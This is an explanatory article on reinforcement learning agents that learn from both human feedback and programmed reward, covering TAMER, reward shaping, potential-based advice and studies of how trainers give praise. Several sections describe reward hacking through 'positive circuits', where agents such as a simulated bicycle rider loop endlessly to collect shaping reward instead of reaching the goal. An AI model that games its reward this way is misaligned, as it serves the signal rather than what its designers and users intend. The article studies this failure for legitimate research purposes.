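# Learning from human reward and environment reward at the same time, and what happens when they conflict

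## Two reward signals and the ways they can disagree

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot or a program) learns by trial and error from a number called reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces this number, which might be a game score or a penalty for every second that passes. A person watching the agent can also supply a reward by approving or disapproving of what it has just done. An agent that receives both signals has more to learn from, but the signals often conflict, and the designer has to decide what the agent does when they do. This problem first arose with simple games and robots, and it has arisen again with language models, which developers train partly on human approval and partly on automatic checks.

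### Reward from the environment

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. Environment reward, written R, is the reward the task itself supplies. Older papers call it MDP reward.

A robot vacuum cleaner has to get from the bedroom to its charging dock. It can take a short route through the nursery or a longer one through the kitchen and hallway. The programmer has set the reward at −1 for each move into another room and +10 for the move that ends on the dock. The robot tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) once for each step after the first. With γ = 0.9, the nursery route has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the kitchen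 route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. With γ = 0, the robot is myopic and counts only the next reward, which is −1 on both routes, so it has no reason to prefer either.

The figures 8 and 6.2 are action values. An action value, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, that is, a given rule for choosing actions. Once the values are right the agent needs no further plan, since it can simply take the action with the highest one. The difficulty lies in learning them. One common method is SARSA, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state, action that it learns from. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey of the field, give its update as

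Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

Suppose all values start at 0 and α is 0.5. After one trip through the nursery, the value of the nursery door has fallen to −0.5, so the best move in the house now has a lower value than a door the robot has never tried. Only the last move, onto the dock, has gained value, rising to 5. If the robot takes the same route again, the nursery door rises to 1.5, and further trips bring it towards 8. Each trip carries the effect of the dock's reward back by one room. This hardly matters over three rooms, but it makes learning very slow over hundreds of steps.

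### Reward from a person

Human reward, written H, is a number that a person assigns to the agent's recent behaviour. According to Najar and Chetouani, trainers have given it through buttons, speech, gestures and brain-wave recordings. Any other input that converts to a scale of approval and disapproval, such as a slider, would also work.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin developed TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the best-known way of learning from such a signal. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how the agent builds a model of the trainer, Ĥ, which predicts how much human reward an action in a given state would earn.

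The program first has to work out which action the trainer was judging. This is easy in Tetris, where the agent acts less than once a second. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that a button press refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each time step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

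The program then updates the model by ordinary regression. It averages the features of those steps, weighted by credit, compares the model's prediction with the reward the trainer gave, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. When the trainer is silent, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied. The agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. It doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered where the action leads. It also needs little random exploration, because repeated disapproval lowers the predicted reward of a bad action below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries.

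After two practice runs, nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. The agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. An earlier reinforcement learner had reached only 5 lines by that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The comparison slightly favors TAMER because it leaves out the trainers' practice. Programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually did far better than the TAMER agents, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they saw nothing more they could teach.

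Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern by the information each signal contains. Their example of environment reward is chess, where a typical reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. This signal is sparse and delayed, so a brilliant move and a blunder get the same reward until the game ends. But it is "flawless by definition", since together with the rules it determines what optimal play is. Human reward distinguishes good actions from bad ones within moments, but it is flawed because people make mistakes, have low standards and get bored.

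A reward function determines by definition which behavior is optimal, but that behavior may not be what the programmer wanted.

### Three ways to disagree

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner presses the disapproval button whenever the robot heads for the nursery. The owner may share the programmer's goal of getting the robot to its dock quickly, but wrongly believe that the kitchen route is shorter. The robot's own trips can correct this error, since they will eventually earn a return of 8 through the nursery and 6.2 through the kitchen.

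Sometimes the two rewards seem to conflict only because they measure different things. An owner who knows that the nursery route is shorter might reward the robot's first move with +1, while the environment gives −1 for it. The −1 covers only that step and is added to the rewards for later steps, whereas the +1 is the owner's judgment of the move and its consequences. For this reason, Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, hold that human reward is more like an action value, though a noisy and slightly late one, than like environment reward.

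A trainer's verdict on an action can itself be interpreted in more than one way. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, contrast TAMER with COACH, a method that interprets feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent usually does in that state. Under this interpretation, a trainer praises an improvement but stops once it becomes routine, even though the trainer's opinion of the action hasn't changed. A TAMER agent cannot represent this, because its model assumes that the verdict on an action does not depend on the agent's current habits. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a test with synthetic feedback, the success of such algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback was of the type they assumed.

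The two signals can also disagree because the owner wants something that the coded reward omits. Suppose a child is asleep in the nursery, and the owner wants the robot to stay out despite knowing that the route through it is shorter. More experience cannot help the robot, because every trip past the cot earns the full return of 8 and confirms that the route is best under the coded reward.

This is hard because one button press can fit several of these explanations. An owner who presses −1 at the nursery door may have a false belief about distance, may have raised their standard since last week, or may be reacting to the sleeping child. The agent should trust the owner less in the first case, rescale the number in the second, and change its goal in the third, but the −1 alone does not indicate which case applies. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly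 notes that human feedback may concern one action, a goal the agent has misread, a general preference, or the limits of acceptable help, and that a system should not treat these as interchangeable.

### Where the human signal can enter

A value-based reinforcement learner turns reward into action values, values into a policy, and the policy into a choice. Najar and Chetouani classify methods by which of these four stages the human signal alters. The first four rows of the table below are TAMER+RL methods, which combine Ĥ with learning from environment reward. The human weight, β, sets how strongly the human signal counts.

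| Point of entry | Method | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | Learn from R + βĤ instead of R |
| Action values | Q augmentation | Use Q + βĤ both to choose actions and to update Q |
| Action choice | Action biasing | Use Q + βĤ to choose actions, but update Q as usual |
| Action choice | Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise let the reinforcement learner choose |
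| Policy | Policy shaping | Treat feedback as evidence about which action is best, and combine it with the agent's own policy |

The same feedback can have different effects depending on where it enters the agent's computation. Suppose the robot has learned the correct values, 8 for the nursery door and 6.2 for the kitchen door, and the owner has taught it an Ĥ of −1 for the first and +1 for the second. Under action biasing with β = 1, the totals are 7 and 7.2, so the robot goes through the kitchen. Now suppose the owner also praises the next move, from kitchen to hallway, with +1. Action biasing still gives 7 and 7.2 in the bedroom, because it counts only the feedback on the current choice. Reward shaping also counts later praise, so the total for the kitchen route rises to 8.1. An agent that accumulates praise this way may go round in circles to get more of it, a problem that Knox and Stone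 call "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

Policy shaping does without adding rewards and values. In an algorithm called Advise, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the trainer labels actions right or wrong, and the designer sets a number C, the probability that a label is correct. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

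C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong", this comes to about 94%. The agent multiplies this figure by the probability that its own learning assigns to the action, then rescales so that all action probabilities sum to one. A trainer with C = 0.5 is guessing and has no influence. The method works fairly well when the trainer is mistaken about how to earn the reward. But it doesn't separately represent aims that the reward leaves out, so it treats an owner protecting a sleeping child like any other trainer with some rate of error.

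The labels for these methods are not quite settled, so a method's formula identifies it more reliably than its name. Najar and Chetouani class Advise as policy shaping, while Zhang and colleagues put it among the methods that read feedback as reward. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "policy shaping" both for one of the four points of entry and for all of them together.

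The designer also chooses when the person trains the agent. In sequential learning, the person trains the agent first, and the finished Ĥ then influences learning from environment reward. This suits tasks where practice takes few resources at first, for instance in a simulator, and more later. In simultaneous learning, both signals arrive together, and the person can step in whenever the agent goes wrong. Knox and Stone (2012) point out that this flexibility creates a conflict. The trainer needs to see the agent respond at once, but an agent that responds fully discards what it has already learned from the environment.

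A sequential learner can reduce the human weight β on a fixed schedule, but this doesn't work for a simultaneous learner because new feedback may arrive at any time. Knox and Stone instead let β rise in situations where the person has recently given feedback and fall gradually when the feedback stops.

### Which signal has the last word

Fading the human weight eventually settles conflicts in favor of the environment reward. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied the weight in action biasing by 0.98 after every episode. With that schedule, the robot vacuum cleaner that starts at β = 1 goes back to the nursery after six episodes, because it chooses the kitchen door only while β is above 0.9. This is the intended result if the owner was wrong about the distance, but if a child is asleep in the nursery, the robot has unlearned the one thing the owner needed to teach it.

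One view is that the environment reward has final authority. Knox and Stone say that in all TAMER+RL methods, only the environment reward specifies optimal behaviour, while Ĥ "provides guidance but not an objective". This makes sense where people have agreed on the goal beforehand and can measure it. A careless trainer then only delays the agent's learning, because the trainer's influence fades. Reward shaping usually follows the same convention. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a setting in which the agent trains on the sum of both signals, but researchers judge its performance by the environment reward alone.

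The other view treats the environment reward as evidence of what people want, because a person wrote it. Bahrpeyma notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is only an imperfect proxy for the intended objective. Feedback from someone watching the agent work is further evidence of that objective, and may reveal what the programmer forgot. The original TAMER went further and removed the environment reward from learning altogether, so that the trainer alone defined the goal. The obvious objection is that the trainer's boredom and false beliefs then shape the goal too.

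The choice of view affects how one reads the experiments. Even in the 2009 study, where the agents never received the environment reward, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for it and scored the agents by it. That is a sensible test of whether people can teach a known task, but it cannot detect when a person is correcting a bad reward function. By that measure, a vacuum cleaner that has learned to let the child sleep scores 6.2 instead of a possible 8, and its owner counts as a poor teacher. Scoring by the owner's approval would have the opposite problem, since a robot that had faithfully learned the owner's mistake about the distance would get a perfect score.

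## What theory says about adding human reward to environment reward

Most of the theory on combining the two signals concerns reward shaping, in which the agent learns from the sum of the environment reward and a weighted human reward, R + βH. The main question is whether adding the human reward changes which policies are optimal. If it doesn't, the shaping is policy-invariant. Policy invariance is desirable if the environment reward defines success, but it prevents the human reward from making any lasting correction to a faulty environment reward.

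### A loop that pays more than the goal

Suppose an agent moves through a corridor of three cells, A, B and Goal. From A it can only step forward to B. From B it can step forward to Goal, which ends the episode, or back to A. The environment reward is 1 for reaching Goal and 0 for every other step. The trainer understands the task and gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

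Suppose the agent learns from R + βH with β = 1. If it steps forward from B, it earns 1 from the environment and 1 from the trainer, and the episode is over with a return of 2. If it steps back, it loses 0.5, but the next step forward earns 1, which is worth 0.95 after discounting, and the agent is in B again. Each lap brings in 0.45. A lap takes two steps, so each one counts for 0.95² = 0.9025 as much as the lap before, and looping for ever is worth

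(−0.5 + 0.95) / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 4.6.

An agent that maximises this sum walks back and forth forever, although both signals favour the goal and the trainer has judged every step correctly. Looping is worth about 4.6β and finishing is worth 1 + β, so the agent loops only if β, the weight on the human reward, exceeds about 0.28. Harsher penalties would also prevent looping. With β = 1, finishing is better if the trainer penalises each step back by more than about 0.76.

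Knox and Stone call a loop with a net gain in reward a positive circuit. Their argument is clearest when γ = 1, the usual setting for tasks that end at a goal, because the loop's return is then infinite and exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Even at γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step has a return of about 50.

One experiment measured how often this happens with real feedback, using reward models learned from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. New agents maximised the predicted human reward at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1 all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99 all but one did. For 16 of the 19 models, the agents collected more predicted human reward at every discount factor where they failed completely than at any where they did better.

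The 19 trainers had been teaching myopic agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 other people train agents on a grid, with each agent already using the discount factor being tested. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Positive circuits are common because most trainers give more praise than criticism.

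Heavier discounting stops the agent from looping in the corridor. At γ = 0.5, the praise for stepping forward again is worth 0.5, which only cancels the penalty, so looping is worth 0 and the agent finishes. With β = 1, the agent prefers looping only if γ is above about 0.9, and below about 0.82 it prefers finishing however large β is. But an agent that learns from the sum of the two rewards must discount both at the same rate. At γ = 0.5, an environment reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step is worth about two millionths, so the agent would hardly learn from a distant goal.

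Action biasing avoids this dilemma because its action values come from the environment reward alone. In B, the correct values are 1 for stepping forward and 0.9025 for stepping back, since a step back delays the goal by two steps. With β = 1, the totals are 2 and about 0.4, so the agent finishes, as it would at any β.

This protects the agent from praise that accumulates, but not from praise for the wrong action. In B, the correct values of stepping forward and stepping back differ by less than 0.1, so if a mistaken trainer rated the step back 0.1 higher than the step forward, an agent with correct values and a constant β of 1 would step back every time.

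Loops of this kind were a problem before TAMER. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that when the agent received an extra reward for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely. The arithmetic is the same even though the extra reward came from the program rather than a person.

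### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that an agent learning from R + F has the same optimal policies as an agent learning from R alone.

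In the corridor, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(Goal) = 0. Stepping from A to B gives a bonus of 0.95, and stepping from B to either neighbour gives a bonus of −1. An agent that loops from B loses 1 and then gains 0.95, which is worth 0.9025 after discounting. Each lap therefore loses 0.0975, measured from the start of that lap, and the discounted total over endless laps is −1. An agent that finishes from B also gets a bonus of −1. With the environment reward included, finishing is worth 0 and looping is worth −1, so the gap between them is 1, the same as without the bonuses.

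This works for any path through any task. The agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and loses it on departure, so everything cancels except the potential of the state where it started:

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The leftover term depends on the agent's current state, not on its next action, so the ranking of the agent's actions stays the same.

One condition for the cancellation is that the γ in the bonus must be the task's own discount factor. People sometimes leave it out in practice, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). In the corridor with Φ(B) = 3, leaving γ out of the bonus makes looping worth about −1.5 and finishing worth −2, so the agent goes back to looping.

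The potential of the final state also matters. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) points out that when an episode ends, the last potential remains in the sum, and suggests setting it to zero. With Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(Goal) = −2, finishing would be worth 1 − 1.9 − 1 = −1.9, less than the −1 that looping would still be worth. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* add that when γ = 1, the formula for F need not hold in the absorbing state, which the agent can never leave.

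Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because any other bonus changes it in some task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version, from 1975, of the result that potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policy, and stress that the converse depends on an assumption about the transitions. A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. The trainer's +1 and −0.5 are harmless in the corridor at γ = 0.5, and would be harmless at any γ if the agent couldn't step back.

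This trainer's feedback would be potential-based if the reward for stepping onto the goal were about +4.6 instead of +1. With Φ(A) at about −5.4, Φ(B) at about −4.6 and Φ(Goal) at 0, the formula gives that value and reproduces the trainer's +1 for stepping from A to B and −0.5 for stepping back. The last step has to give as much reward as looping forever. A person pressing a button has no way to work out this value, and in a larger task it would differ from state to state.

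Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates throughout as a learner without the bonus whose initial action values already include the potential. In the corridor, starting both of B's action values at 1 therefore has the same effect as the bonus. Either way, the agent's first step from A to B raises the value of that step before the agent has ever seen the goal.

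A potential is thus an initial guess that experience gradually replaces. According to the Brown University slides, a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. Even a good potential may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only marginal gains in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which made them easier to tune. The corridor example shows the same difference in sensitivity. If the designer multiplies Φ by ten, finishing still beats looping by exactly 1, whereas raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes the agent loop.

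### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

Trainers usually judge actions, whereas Φ(s) describes only states. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on the action as well, with the bonus

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The term left over after cancellation is now −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before comparing them. Suppose the designer sets Φ(B, forward) to 1 and every other potential to 0 to encourage the last step. The leftover term then subtracts 1 from the learned value of that step, which falls to 0, while the step back keeps its value of about 0.9. The agent would go the wrong way if it compared these numbers directly. Once it adds the potential back, the values are 1 and 0.9 again.

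In their tutorial *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor warn that a potential meant to encourage an action can produce a negative reward for it. Praise can also disappear when it is given for the same action in consecutive states. If the designer sets the potential of stepping forward to 1 in both A and B, the step from A earns 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. Harutyunyan and colleagues object to action potentials for this reason, since a person who wants to encourage an action in two states may not know that one leads to the other.

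The same algebra applies to Q augmentation. If the agent uses Q + βĤ on both sides of the update and when choosing actions, it learns just as it would with the action potential Φ = βĤ. Q augmentation with fixed Ĥ and β therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Action biasing with a constant β does not guarantee this, as the example of the trainer who preferred the step back shows.

Trainers also change their minds. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential over states may change while the agent learns, provided that the program records each potential at the moment of arrival:

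F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent reached s and t′ the time at which it reached s′. Suppose the trainer raises Φ(B) from 1 to 2 while the agent is standing in B. The agent gained the old potential when it arrived, so it must give up 1 when it leaves. If the program deducted 2, the gain and the loss would no longer cancel.

### Dynamic potential-based advice

These extensions still require someone to supply a potential. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method for turning any reward function into a potential automatically. The agent keeps a second set of action values, Φ, which it learns from the negative of the trainer's reward:

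Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η [−H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

where η is a learning rate. At each step, the program uses the latest values of Φ as a changing action potential and computes the bonus from them. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −H(s, a) plus the discounted potential the agent can expect at its next step. When the program subtracts this from γΦ(s′, a′), the future terms cancel on average and H(s, a) remains.

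An agent that always steps forward in the corridor ends up with Φ(B, forward) = −1 and Φ(A, forward) = −1 − 0.95 = −1.95. The bonus for stepping from A to B is then 0.95 × (−1) + 1.95 = 1, which is what the trainer gave for that step. The agent thus receives the trainer's original reward, but because that reward now comes from a potential, the theorem's guarantee appears to apply.

The agent normally has to add an action potential back to its learned values before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the term to add is Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning. If every potential started at zero, the agent would then have nothing to add and could take the action with the highest learned value.

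The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The advice was +1 for every move right or down. When this was added directly to the environment reward, the agent got worse with practice because it learned to follow a loop instead of heading for the goal. With dynamic potential-based advice, the agent learned considerably faster than without advice.

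In their other task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the advice rewarded pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning towards. Over the last tenth of training, their agent kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 steps out of a possible 10,000, compared with 9,511 for the agent that received the advice as a direct bonus and 5,115 for the agent without advice. Loops do little harm in this task because the aim is to keep going as long as possible.

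For these figures, each method used its own best discount factor. When all of them used γ = 0.8, the dynamic method still led with 8,662 steps. A version that used the advice directly as the potential, without learning Φ, reached only 80 steps, far fewer than the agent with no advice.

The corridor shows that something in the theory had to be wrong. If the bonus equals H on average, the agent is learning from R + H, and an agent that maximises R + H goes round the loop forever. No method can pass on the trainer's full reward to an agent that simply picks the action with the highest learned value and also guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The grid experiment couldn't show whether the guarantee holds, because it used only helpful advice and ran for 100 episodes, while the guarantee also covers bad advice and concerns the agent's final behaviour.

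### The current potential, not the initial one

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the 2015 derivation five years later. When the agent evaluates an action at time t, the potentials cancel from t onward and leave −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential. The 2015 derivation started the sum at time zero, so its result holds only for the first state and action the agent encounters. Starting every potential at zero doesn't help, because Φ moves away from zero as soon as the agent learns from the trainer.

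In the corridor, the two corrections lead to opposite choices. The table gives the values in B once learning has settled.

| From B | Learned value with the bonus | Current potential Φₜ | Total with initial potential (0) | Total with current potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Loop for ever | 4.6 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

The last column contains the values under the environment reward alone, so an agent that adds the current potential goes to the goal.

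To test this, Behboudian and colleagues built a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.3. A "bad expert" gave +1 for every move away from the goal. The agent with the original method never settled on the shortest path, even when its initial rate of random exploration was raised from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. The agent with the corrected method found the shortest path, as did an ordinary SARSA agent without advice.

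Behboudian and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a "good expert", who gave +1 for every move towards the goal. The corrected agent again found the shortest path, but it took longer than the agent that had received no advice, which they had not expected. Their explanation is that praise makes Φ negative, and that the potential the agent adds when it chooses is more negative than the earlier one from which the program computed the bonus. The difference counts against the action the expert praised.

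One step in the corridor shows the effect. Suppose all values start at 0 and both learning rates are 0.5. The agent steps from B to the goal, and the trainer gives +1. The program computes the bonus from the old potential, which was 0, so the learned value rises to 0.5 from the environment reward alone. Φ(B, forward) falls to −0.5, so their total is 0, the same as for the untried step back. Without advice, the total for stepping forward would be 0.5. After a second visit, it is 0.25 with advice and 0.75 without. The corrected agent's total eventually reaches 1, but the praise slows it down.

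In these tests, the original method made good advice useful but let bad advice override the environment reward. The correction prevented this but made good advice no longer useful. The 2 by 2 grid is too small to show how often the original method would fail in practice, but a single failure is enough to refute a claimed guarantee, and the derivation explains why this one occurred.

### Explicit shaping

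Behboudian and colleagues' own solution leaves the reward alone. In policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the environment reward only, and learns Φ from the advice as a separate value function. When it acts, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the minus sign is there because Φ still holds the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The constant C thus sets how many episodes pass before the advice has no influence.

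This resembles action biasing with a fading weight, except that Φ adds up future advice, whereas TAMER's Ĥ covers only the current action. Behboudian and colleagues consider their version more general because the agent accounts for the long-term consequences of following the advice. But adding up future advice also brings back the positive circuit. In the corridor, the advice for finishing adds up to 1 and the advice for looping to 4.6, so an agent that has learned both value functions prefers the loop while ξ is above about 0.28. If it knew both functions from the start, it would keep looping through episode 37 with C = 50, and through episode 4 with C = 5.

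In the 2 by 2 grid, the PIES agent found the shortest path despite the bad expert. It learned only slightly faster with the good expert, because an unaided agent needs only a few episodes there. The good expert helped more in the 20 by 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task.

The guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. Once ξ is 0, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner and converges on the optimal policy under the usual conditions, which include enough further exploration. The guarantee therefore comes from fading out the advice, and it would hold for any advice and for many other ways of using it. It also applies only in the limit and doesn't bound how badly the agent may do while ξ is still large, which matters if the agent is a robot that can break something.

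Choosing the speed of the fading, which C sets, is another difficulty. Behboudian and colleagues tried C at 5, 10, 20 and 50 in the small grid and kept the best value for each expert, which was 50 for the good one and 5 for the bad one. They tuned the learning rates separately too. This is a fair way to measure the method's best performance, but a designer who knows which C to pick already knows whether the advice is good, and could ignore it if it isn't.

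Brys and Taylor describe a "hidden tuning problem" in shaping research generally. In most papers, the researchers do a lot of tuning before the experiment, which also uses up experience. Brys and Taylor suggest running many shapings at once, with different scales and rules of thumb, and combining the resulting choices.

### Replacing the schedule with a bandit

In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023), the program learns during training how useful the advice is. At the start of each episode, it chooses to follow either Q or the advice values Φ, and at the end it records the environment reward the agent collected. This makes the problem a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of choosing repeatedly between options ("arms") whose rewards are unknown.

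Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that an arm's average payoff stays constant. Here it doesn't, because a policy based on Q starts out badly and improves as the agent learns. If the advice quickly yields a mediocre payoff while Q yields almost nothing, an ordinary algorithm may settle on the advice long before Q has been trained enough to overtake it.

Satsangi and Behboudian propose three algorithms that allow for this improvement. The simplest, Lazy PIES, picks each arm with equal probability until the advice's average return falls below Q's, then drops the advice for good. Racing PIES and UCB-PIES forecast future returns with small neural networks that cannot predict a decline. Racing PIES picks between the arms at random and drops the advice once the optimistic estimate of its returns is lower than the pessimistic estimate for Q. UCB-PIES always picks the arm with the higher optimistic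 estimate. Lazy PIES and Racing PIES never drop Q, and the claim that they are policy invariant depends on this rule.

The first test of UCB-PIES was an artificial problem with one arm that gave a constant reward of 0.5 and another whose reward rose by 0.01 with each use, up to a ceiling between 0.05 and 0.95. A common algorithm that mostly takes the arm with the best past average stayed with the constant arm even when the other would eventually have given nearly twice the reward. UCB-PIES identified the better arm at all four ceilings tested, though it lost some reward when the ceiling was 0.25, because it kept testing the improving arm until it could rule that arm out.

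One experiment on a 20 by 20 grid used advice that was "friendly but sub-optimal". The advice rewarded moves to the east, which led to an exit worth 5. The real goal, in the far corner, was worth 100. The common algorithm kept returning to the exit. UCB-PIES found the route to the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES took longer. With good advice, all three algorithms learned faster than the agent without advice. All three also recovered from advice that pointed directly away from the goal.

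These results are useful because nobody had to tell the program in advance how good the advice was. The theory behind them is less secure. The forecasts rest on the assumptions that an arm's expected return never falls and that it depends only on how often the program has used that arm. But the advice is supposed to help because Q learns from the episodes in which the agent follows it, so the return from Q also depends on the use of the other arm. Racing PIES also treats successive forecasts as independent samples, although the program fits each one to largely the same data. Satsangi and Behboudian themselves call the assumptions about returns strong. Lazy PIES needs neither of them, but it can drop good advice after an unlucky run. The advice in all the experiments came from fixed rules or trained programs, so they don't show how the algorithms would cope with a person who gets tired or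 changes standards.

All three algorithms evaluate the advice by the environment reward it earns. In the corridor, this would reveal the positive circuit, because an agent that follows the advice values never reaches the goal and earns no environment reward. The same test would lead the algorithms to drop the owner's advice to keep the vacuum cleaner out of the nursery, whatever the owner's reason.

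## Studies of how people give reward

The trainer in the corridor creates a loop by giving more praise for each step forward than criticism for each step back. Whether real people do the same is an empirical question. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have recorded how about a thousand people reward and punish simulated learners. The participants' habits produce reward that differs from what reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for, and each habit has a different effect when an agent adds human reward to environment reward.

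### Praise and guidance in a virtual kitchen

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal ran one of the first studies of how people give reward and published it in 2006 and 2008. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot added the trainer's reward to the environment reward and tried to maximise the sum, with a discount factor of 0.75.

The trainers used reward both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide what it did next, for example by pointing it to an object it should use. The robot could not distinguish the two and credited all reward to its previous action, so a hint given after a mistake reinforced the mistake. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave trainers a separate way to suggest actions, which improved learning. They also noticed that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

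*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when the robot usually performed worst. Over the whole study, 69.8% of the feedback was positive. Thomaz and Breazeal suggested that people may have been trying to encourage the robot.

Encouragement of this kind can cancel part of the environment reward. The robot vacuum cleaner loses 1 for each move into another room, which favors finishing in fewer moves. If its owner gives praise worth an average of 1 per move regardless of where it goes, and β is 1, the praise cancels the penalty on average, and extra moves reduce the robot's return only through discounting.

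### How much people praise

Knox and Stone found the same generosity in records from two of their experiments, in which 27 people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive than negative reward.

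All these agents were myopic, but some in the grid experiment with 42 people were far-sighted. Knox and Stone recruited the trainers online and had them teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 steps. One key gave +1, another gave −1, and pressing a key repeatedly sent a stronger signal. Each trainer got an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after five visits to the water or after 300 steps, which took about four minutes.

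Performance worsened as the discount factor rose. Agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 were significantly less likely than myopic agents to reach the water all five times, while the difference at γ = 0.7 was not significant. All ten trainers of myopic agents gave mostly positive reward, as did five of the eight at γ = 0.7, but most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave mostly negative reward. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of positive to negative reward.

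This is probably because only a trainer who criticises a lot can get a far-sighted agent to finish. One trainer at γ = 0.9 noticed that the robot barely responded to rewards and wrote, "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

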